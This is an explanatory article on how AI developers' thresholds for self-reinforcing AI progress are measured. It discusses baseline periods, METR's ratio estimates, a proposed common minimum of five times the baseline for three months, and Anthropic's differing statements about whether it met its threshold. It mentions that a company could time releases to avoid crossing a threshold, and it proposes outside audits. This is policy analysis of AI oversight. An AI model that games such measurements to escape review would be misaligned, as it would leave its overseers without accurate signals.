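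The second baseline can change the result. Suppose progress held steady at 14 points a year, and Anthropic judged that without AI it would have slowed to 7. The actual rate is double the first baseline, the rate without AI, but only equal to the second, the earlier rate, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing progress, and a constant rate gives little reason to expect more acceleration. It admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

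METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is just below the threshold of 2.0. A baseline 5% lower would raise it to 2.0, and one 20% higher would reduce it to 1.6. The policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest sustained earlier rate, but METR used a baseline period that may have been slow. With the required baseline, the ratio could only stay the same or fall.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' policies and proposed a common minimum. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number attached. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate for a year, which adds one year of progress. OpenAI's adds the same amount if sustained for three months, since five times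 the usual rate produces 15 months of progress in that time instead of three. The proposed minimum is therefore five times the baseline rate for at least three months, measured on the ECI.

They argue that the baseline has to come from a fixed period. If a company's progress gets 50% faster every year, comparing each year with the one before always gives a ratio of 1.5, so it never shows a doubling. Compared with a fixed first year, progress is 2.25 times as fast by the third.

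The test of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the result also depends on the comparison model. Measured from Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, Anthropic's index rose at 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the test's baseline of 16.4. Measured from Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier, the ratio is 3.29. Both ratios are below five but well above Anthropic's own mark of two. Using Anthropic's fitted trend of 13.6 points a year as the baseline would raise them to 3.2 and 4.0.

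These ratios are also noisy. If each score has an error of two points, the first ratio is uncertain by about 0.5 and the second by about 1.0, which is a good reason for the three-month minimum. It doesn't prevent gaming, however. The paper notes that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold, and suggests that outside auditors may need to see models before they are released.

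In the end, a forecast settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold, under a policy that counts a doubling the company observes *or expects*. Anthropic had said in August that it hadn't crossed the threshold, which METR later questioned. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't taken part in the assessment, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a stock-market filing a day later, it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), who follows the days after 6 November in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, says both statements can be true.

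The policy pairs the threshold with stronger security, comprehensive logging of internal AI development and outside review, but crossing it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in some cases, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

Outsiders can't yet check the forecast behind the filing. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said Anthropic's coming report would cover where the company stands relative to the policy. For outsiders to check the determination, that report would have to give the baseline period, the models on each side of it, the dates it assigns to unreleased models, and the growth rate Anthropic expects next.
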